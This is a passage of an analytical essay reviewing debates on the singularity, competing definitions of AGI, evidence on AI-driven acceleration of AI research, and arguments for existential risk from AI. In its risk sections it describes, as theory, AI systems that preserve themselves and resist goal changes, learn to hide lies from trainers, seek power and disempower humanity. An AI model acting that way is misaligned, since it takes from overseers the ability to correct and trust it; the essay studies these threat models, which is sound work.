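Jaiswal (2025) summarises the article's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace the movements, through transhumanism, to early twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that discriminatory attitudes and a fixation on IQ have survived in them. They also find that the movements share a belief about the end of history, in which an AGI with the right values would solve all our problems and one with the wrong values would destroy us. Gebru and Torres call this utopia and this apocalypse "two sides of the same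 coin".

They also have a practical complaint. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics think the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of all alignment research.

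### Whether a shared history ties the claims together

Gebru and Torres have good evidence for the shared history. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and More all took part in the 1998 debate on the Extropians' email list. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the term, Torres adds that Kurzweil was active in the movement, and that the Singularity Summit helped the AI company DeepMind get its first funding.

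But the people on that list disagreed about the singularity, and More expected only a surge. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections, from which we can infer little about how any of them will vote. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, the futurist David Wood also warns against inferring the rest of someone's views from their defense of one of these philosophies.

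Torres replies that neither they nor Gebru ever claimed that everyone in the bundle agrees. In Torres's view, the seven movements differ from one another but look alike when compared with the full range of ideologies. Torres defines membership by the desire to create posthumans. That definition includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the most advanced AI research until someone solves alignment, and Gil Verdon, who wants superintelligence as soon as possible. Torres regards their disagreement as a small one between people who hope for nearly the same future.

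This grouping may describe their hopes accurately, but it leaves out their views on risk. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres says that the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. If so, people can share the whole vision and still disagree about the risk.

Torres's own views also show that someone can believe in a serious risk of extinction while rejecting transhumanism, longtermism and the hope of a good singularity. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" than to save us from the dying sun a billion years from now.

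They have a better case when they point to the history of the concept. Torres says that Bostrom first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism. Bostrom's one-sentence definition from 2002 does not mention posthumans, but three of his four classes of existential risk do. Under his 2013 scheme, a permanent refusal to build superintelligence could still count as a catastrophe. Someone who rejects transhumanism has good reason to reject that part of the classification, but people with almost any values can want to prevent extinction.

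Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is true when the probabilities are high. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies means about 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, and nobody needs longtermism to take that seriously. For very small probabilities the philosophy matters a great deal, because counting future people changes the result of Bostrom's calculation from 80 lives to 100 million.

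In reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* also turns the critics' method against them, arguing that Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarianism echoes theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If questionable origins were enough to refute a claim, this would count against the critics too. An idea's origins are more useful as a guide to which assumptions need checking. The fixation on IQ is worth checking because many forecasts of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. If that assumption is wrong, those forecasts are unreliable, whether or not eugenicists ever held it.

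Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test one that is supposed to do anything. This is one of their strongest arguments, and it does not depend on the history. They use it as a reason not to build AGI, but it is also a reason to take warnings about AGI seriously, since a company that cannot test its system for safety cannot show that the warnings are mistaken.

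When one claim is a premise of another, rejecting the first removes a reason to believe the second. Someone who fears extinction from AI only because they expect an intelligence explosion would lose that reason if the explosion turned out to be impossible, but they would still have reason to fear an engineered virus.

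## Whether reaching AGI is the singularity, 2010 to 2026

Some writers call the arrival of AGI itself the singularity, without requiring an intelligence explosion. The futurist David Wood opens his Transpolitica essay by describing the Singularity as "the anticipated creation of Artificial General Intelligence". This definition is practical because people can test machines for general ability now, without waiting for growth to become infinite or for their forecasts to fail.

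A few lines later, however, Wood gives a definition that requires much more than AGI. He describes the Singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that starts when AIs are comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. If the first AGI only matched people, cost more than the staff it could replace, and took forty years to spread through the economy, its arrival would be the Singularity under Wood's opening phrase but not under his longer definition.

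If "singularity" and "AGI" mean the same thing, it makes no sense to ask whether one leads to the other. The underlying question remains, but it has to be asked in different terms.

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) defined the singularity as the achievement of an AGI that surpasses human intelligence, and tried to measure how close it is. They chose nine abilities, including creativity, learning and the initiative to find interesting problems, and gave each a starting probability of 50 percent. They then raised these probabilities using Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The evidence was seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess and the poker program Libratus's winnings against professionals. The average across the nine abilities was 83 percent.

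They label this figure the probability of the singularity in their table of results, and in their conclusion they interpret it as the chance that AGI will come about. They also write that an AGI could improve itself recursively and would almost certainly have effects beyond human control, but the seven achievements they cite provide no evidence for that. AlphaZero comes closest, because it taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but this did not make it better at designing AI.

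The figure is doubtful even as an estimate for AGI. Two of the nine abilities stayed at 50 percent for lack of evidence, and another reached only 60 percent. If an AGI needed all nine, and they were independent, the estimate should be the product of their probabilities, about 14 percent.

### Chalmers's two further steps

Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, so reaching AGI only begins his argument. He distinguishes three levels:

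- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

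Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument implies a date. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

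The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since improving the process does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning seems much more likely to be extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

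The word "easily" matters because if every small gain required ten times as much electricity, engineers could improve the method in principle but might soon have to stop. An opponent could also argue that people are close to the highest intelligence possible, or that they can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more intelligent. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed a version of this without stating it. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement takes intelligence past 100 times its starting level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence rises only about 21 percent in total.

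Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious objection of this kind, but that small gains in ability could just as well bring larger gains in the next generation. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. The example shows that a little more ability can matter enormously for a particular problem, but not that the next problem will be no harder. Chalmers adds that the thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

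A "defeater" is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately keeps the term this narrow. If it covered everything that could prevent a singularity, the argument would show only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's laboratories would be a defeater. If minds above a certain level could not design better ones, that limit would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

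Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they thought the United States would not attempt one, for fear that another country would develop the technology first. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create a successor might be enough to start the explosion, unless others already existed and could restrain it.

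An essay republished by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, criticized Chalmers for refusing to define AI, AI+ or AI++ when he presented the argument in a talk. The 2010 paper defines all three, but the definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without that assumption. The new version requires only an ability, such as programming, that grows as systems use it to build their successors, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Each link is a separate factual question, so an explosion in programming ability might bring an explosion in science without increasing wisdom or happiness.

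### What counts as AGI, and when it would arrive

Chalmers's first level is close to AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it. Other definitions set different thresholds, and under some of them AGI would come only after an intelligence explosion.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Designing AI is a tiny part of that work, so a company could automate all of its AI research while machines still did little nursing, building or selling. If that research set off an intelligence explosion, AGI by this definition would arrive during or after it.

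In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one reaches the median of adults who have the relevant skill, and the scale continues through "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", or better than everyone. They placed ChatGPT at the emerging level, so by that measure AGI had already arrived without an intelligence explosion. They also rated autonomy separately from ability, so a machine could be an expert AGI even if it did nothing without a person's approval. Such a machine would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a high degree of autonomy.

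*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 percent, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper uses a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all AI research and development without human input.

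A machine might score 100 percent on a test of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult and still be unable to start an intelligence explosion, because such an adult usually cannot do AI research. Another machine might be a recursive AI without being an AGI if it never formed long-term memories but kept excellent notes and used them to design its successor.

| Threshold for AGI | Likely place relative to an explosion | Reason |
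|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's "emerging" level | Before | Chatbots reached it in 2023 |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Before or at the start | If AI research is among the tasks, the machine equals a typical AI researcher |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Before or after | Most educated adults cannot design AI, and an AI that can may lack some of the ten |
| OpenAI's charter | During or after, if AI research is automated first | Most valuable work lies outside AI research |
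| DeepMind's "superhuman" level | After | This level is superintelligence |

Two people who forecast AGI for the same year may therefore disagree about whether it will start an intelligence explosion or result from one.

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects on the world, because companies and institutions take decades to put a new technology to use. If they are right, AGI by any of these definitions could arrive without the break in history that Wood's longer definition requires.

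Their argument is stronger for hospitals, courts and factories than for AI companies, which can give their own researchers a new model the day they finish training it. An intelligence explosion confined to AI research might not have to wait for the rest of the economy, at least until it ran short of chips or electricity.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the idea of AGI itself. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a mix of technologies and argue that nobody has a sound account of the general intelligence that machines are supposed to reach. Their objection is a serious problem for definitions that place machines and people on a single scale. It matters less for claims about AI research, since people can check whether a program has shortened a training run without agreeing on what intelligence is.

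### Whether an explosion needs AGI

An AGI that equalled the median human at most tasks would not be much use in an AI laboratory until it learned to do AI research, because the median human has never trained a model. Conversely, a system might be very good at AI research and poor at most other tasks.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the path to superintelligence need not start at the human level, provided that some less intelligent system could design a better one, and so on. He doubted that such systems existed, since people were the clearest example of designers able to do this. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, likewise focuses on the automation of AI research and cites economic models in which this compresses many years of progress into months.

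Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*:

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Running experiments |
| AI-technology | Software and the design of chips | Designing and manufacturing new chips |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and the quantity of chips produced | Building factories and power supplies |

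The software loop can run fastest, because a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has one. But it may run out of improvements, or need more computing power than existing chips provide. In that case the slower loops could still produce an explosion, which would start gradually and gain speed.

The loops also differ in how general the AI has to be. A software explosion, which could happen soonest, needs AGI least, because skill at programming, mathematics and designing experiments might be enough. A full-stack explosion would need machines that could also build factories, run mines and repair equipment. Those machines would probably meet most definitions of AGI and have physical skills that many of those definitions do not require.

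### How much AI research machines can do

In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, one of Forethought's researchers separates two conclusions that people often draw together. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research. The second is that once it does, progress will keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He breaks the feedback loop into stages:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
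2. More research work adds to the total research effort, even if computing power stays the same.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Most of the evidence from late 2026 concerns the first stage. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which an AI model succeeds in half its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

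METR's widely shared chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

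The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer cannot readily check whether a new direction for research is a good choice.

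The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

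Equal increases in time horizon can also reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to thirty therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady doubling on METR's chart could hide changes in how fast ability is improving. It also doesn't show whether AIs contributed to the research, since the horizons could have doubled at the same rate if people had done all of it.

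Companies' records of their own work look less dramatic. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026). It could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI published further measurements under the same main title. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents independently completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model.

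Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue against the forecasters. He reports that extrapolations from METR's chart put the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time at 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart predicted. Real projects have unclear goals and unfamiliar code, so the internal figures are probably the better guide to how soon a laboratory could do without its staff. A large speed-up could still come before then, because a researcher can hand over the half of the tasks that the agents do well.

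METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested that kind of help directly. It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the better researchers simply chose the better model. But this was a pilot with a single task, and success on that task was unusually easy to measure. Inventing a new kind of training is harder to score and matters more to an intelligence explosion, because improvements to existing methods eventually run out.

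### Whether the loop is speeding up

The strongest evidence about the whole loop comes from inside Anthropic. Over about eleven weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range for the estimate, from 1.3 to 3 times.

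Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that finding.

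*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than twice the research work. AI models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. In one example, computing power contributes one unit of progress a year and algorithms contribute two. To double the total from three to six without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute five units, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two contributed equally at the start, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much.

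Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty, she assumes that this progress has sped up two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

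The answer depends heavily on the assumption that progress rises with the square root of labour. If it rose only with the cube root, the same speed-up in algorithms would take eight to twenty-seven times as much labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff had little value as evidence, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have in answering such surveys accurately.

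In response to the Anthropic study, Davidson says that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and that an explosion is moderately more likely. The first stage of his loop now looks much stronger to him, because a modest gain in capability brought a large gain in research work. The second stage looks somewhat stronger. Some economists had expected a fixed supply of computing power to cancel out almost any increase in labour, and a doubling of the pace counts against their expectation. Computing power could still become the limit later, especially if some new algorithms work only in much larger models.

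Davidson changed his mind only a little about the third stage. Some of the recent progress came because improvements were easier to find than before. For example, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Improvements may not stay this easy to find, and an explosion would need the pace of progress to keep rising. One doubling is not enough evidence to tell whether it will, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way".

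Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a similar extrapolation. He puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than that group seems to be.

Cotra's extrapolation assumes compounding, while Davidson leaves open whether it will happen. Cotra, Mowshowitz and Davidson were all responding to the same Anthropic study, so their agreement that automation is close is much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. If the study is wrong about how much of the acceleration AI caused, all three have to revise their views.

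Davidson also describes an outcome between stagnation and explosion. Even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks people could not cope with that pace.

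## Whether catastrophe requires an intelligence explosion, 2014 to 2026

Davidson's middle outcome would not be an intelligence explosion. Whether that is reassuring depends on the argument behind the worry, because only some arguments for existential risk from AI require an explosion as a premise.

### Bostrom's argument from speed

The best-known argument that relies on an explosion comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and from Yudkowsky. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets it out roughly as follows:

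1. Once AI systems can improve themselves, superintelligence will probably follow within minutes, hours or days (a "fast" takeoff) or within months or years (a "moderate" one).
2. The project that gets there first will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody can stop it from doing what it wants.
3. Its superintelligence can then become the world's only ultimate decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton.
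4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Whatever that goal is, the superintelligence will probably want to survive and gather resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. So unless people take strong precautions, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe.

The speed of takeoff matters because it determines whether a lead is decisive. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the company will have a superintelligence while its rival still has roughly human-level AI. If takeoff is steady and lasts twenty years, the rival will have nearly equal systems throughout, and governments will have that long to step in.

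Bostrom argues for speed with a ratio. The rate at which AI improves equals the design effort that goes into it divided by the effort each further gain takes. In his model, the system contributes to its own design, and gains become easier as it grows more capable. Its intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times the starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

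The two theses about goals do not depend on speed. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could be superhuman at these and still have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only goal. Bostrom argues that this could be true even if there are objective moral truths, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

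The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not cover how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is just as possible as one that counts sand. To show that there is danger, Bostrom also has to claim that people will probably fail to instil the goals they intend. The reason he gives is that simple goals such as counting would be easier to build in than anything like human values.

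Instrumental convergence is also limited, because it depends on a machine having a goal for the future. Such a machine has a reason to stay in existence, since it can then help to achieve the goal. It also has a reason to stop people from changing the goal, since a later version with different aims would not pursue the present one. A system whose only aim was to finish its current sentence would have little reason to preserve itself or its goal beyond that point.

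Both theses could hold for a machine that reached superhuman ability after forty years of steady progress. The intelligence explosion explains why nobody would be able to stop the machine, but it doesn't explain why the machine would be dangerous.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad thinks the argument's weakest point is the explosion. He follows Eden and his colleagues in giving a singularity hypothesis three parts, and fills them in like this:

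| Part | Thorstad's version |
|---|---|
| A quantity | The general intelligence of artificial agents |
| Accelerating growth | Through self-improvement, this intelligence grows exponentially or faster for a sustained period |
| A discontinuity | Machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with them |

In this version, "singularity" covers a mechanism and a consequence, but the consequence need not be a disaster.

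For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects only to the claim that their intelligence would then grow very fast for a sustained period. His first objection is that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need very strong evidence, beyond showing that it is physically possible. The other four objections describe obstacles to that growth.

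Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. He argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would face it too.

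Bottlenecks can slow a process even if most of it speeds up. Better hardware, for example, needs mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes the chips harder to cool.

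His last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil.

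Thorstad also criticizes the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but designed nothing comparable. Bostrom had assumed that computers kept doubling in capability under roughly constant design effort, which would mean that gains were getting easier. But the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace by spending far more. Without that assumption, Bostrom's model has no historical support for its prediction of infinite capability.

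Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, is a good candidate, but it is hard to interpret because, as Fithian found, equal increases in the horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also the kind of evidence Thorstad wanted, though one doubling in pace is far from the sustained growth he asked about.

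### Replies from readers

In reply to Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader pointed out that in standard economic models, growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas become much harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and that people can turn extra output into more AI workers. Good's intelligence explosion can likewise accelerate even when each improvement is harder than the last. Suppose each doubling of the machines' ability takes one and a half times as much work as the previous one. Because the machines are twice as able after each round, the next round takes three quarters as long. If the first takes 16 months, infinitely many rounds would fit into 64 months.

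A defender of the paper replied that diminishing returns were only one of five reasons for doubt, and that Thorstad was writing about intelligence, not the economy. The reply is fair, but it does not settle the question Good left open, whether difficulty grows faster than ability. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty grows, but not that it would outpace researchers who were themselves improving.

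Another reader objected that intelligent systems work around bottlenecks. If data runs short, engineers can develop algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This works when one input can replace another, but no algorithm removes the need for a chip factory.

A third reader pointed out that even if AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, it would not follow that AI could overpower people. Someone else suggested using "singularity" only for economic growth, when output rises more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26 percent a year, and noted that such growth was compatible with humans remaining easily in control.

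### What the argument for risk loses without an explosion

Thorstad accepts that people can argue for existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion, and he commends the attempt, but he thinks they face three difficulties. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to react. If the machines are less powerful, someone has to show that they could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause one, so a machine that could crash markets or misfire some weapons might fall far short. If the danger is further away, it may be better left to later generations, who will know more about the technology and have more money to spend.

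The last difficulty depends on when AI reaches the human level, not on the lack of an explosion. AI could reach that level in 2028 and then improve gradually, in which case the danger would be near even though it developed slowly. The other two difficulties are more serious.

The more someone's estimate of risk depends on an intelligence explosion, the more it should fall if they stop expecting one. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 25 percent chance, and thinks catastrophe has a 50 percent chance if there is one and 10 percent otherwise. Their total risk is 20 percent. If Thorstad persuades them that an explosion is impossible, the risk halves to 10 percent. It would fall to zero only if they already thought catastrophe was impossible without an explosion.

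### Carlsmith on machines that seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues for another route. His six premises concern the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
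3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions self-improvement. He put the chance that all six are true at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the core of the argument as three claims, which also do not require an intelligence explosion: some capable systems will have goals that conflict with human ones, they will seek power to achieve those goals, and they will permanently disempower humanity.

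Carlsmith also separates five ideas that people often combine under "takeoff": fast progress; discontinuous progress, meaning much faster than past trends predicted; concentrated progress, which leaves one group or machine far ahead; an intelligence explosion, in which AI drives its own progress; and repeated self-improvement by a single system. He thinks that each can matter, but that serious risk can arise without any of them.

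He answers Thorstad's point about competition by dropping the assumption that a single AI would take control (a "singleton"). Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave humans without power, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. Competing systems would protect humans from a dangerous one only if some of them were on humanity's side.

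Extra time could help if early systems misbehave while people can still correct them. Carlsmith calls these incidents warning shots and gives three reasons not to rely on them. First, noticing a problem does not solve it. Second, training a machine not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. Third, some companies or governments may go ahead anyway. He compares this to climate change, where more than a century of warning has not been enough since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

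Thorstad's remaining objection, about what the machines could do, is the strongest. Carlsmith lists abilities such as hacking, making money and gaining social influence, but Thorstad says Carlsmith does not argue at length that these would be enough to disempower everyone by 2070. Carlsmith's best answer is that humans would be in a weak position if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also ran most of science and the economy. People would already have given these systems most of what they needed, so the systems would not have to defeat humanity from outside.

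### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose power in this way even if no machine tried to take it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that suit people, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
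3. The less the systems need people, the less influence people will have over them.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. If one system stops serving people, it can make the others worse.
6. People would eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

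This argument does not involve self-improvement either, or require a sudden jump in ability. But it does depend on machines that can compete with people in almost every role, so it comes close to requiring AGI.

A government funded by taxes on its workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would be weaker if most of its money came from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens. Giving everyone an income would protect people from poverty, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

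Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich while machines make most of the decisions. In the more extreme one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. The extreme case is a catastrophe if nobody can reverse it. Whether the milder case is also a catastrophe depends on what counts as humanity's potential. Someone who cares mainly that people live long and happy lives might not think humanity had lost much.

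One objection is that people would notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose out to those that do, and that the winners will use their wealth to influence politics and culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises this account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel a freedom is under threat often act to restore it, and new technologies have repeatedly provoked organised opposition. The paper therefore predicts that AI will spread unevenly and with much conflict, though it accepts that some paths might still end in disempowerment.

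This criticism is more convincing about the early stages than the later ones. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and an uprising may succeed because soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, strikes and uprisings would not be very effective. People would have to resist while the economy and the state still needed them, which may be before most of them feel any harm.

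### Accumulating damage

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and describes a route that does not need AGI. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligence causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. The accumulative argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause small, separate disruptions.
2. The disruptions spread between connected parts of society.
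3. They make each other worse.
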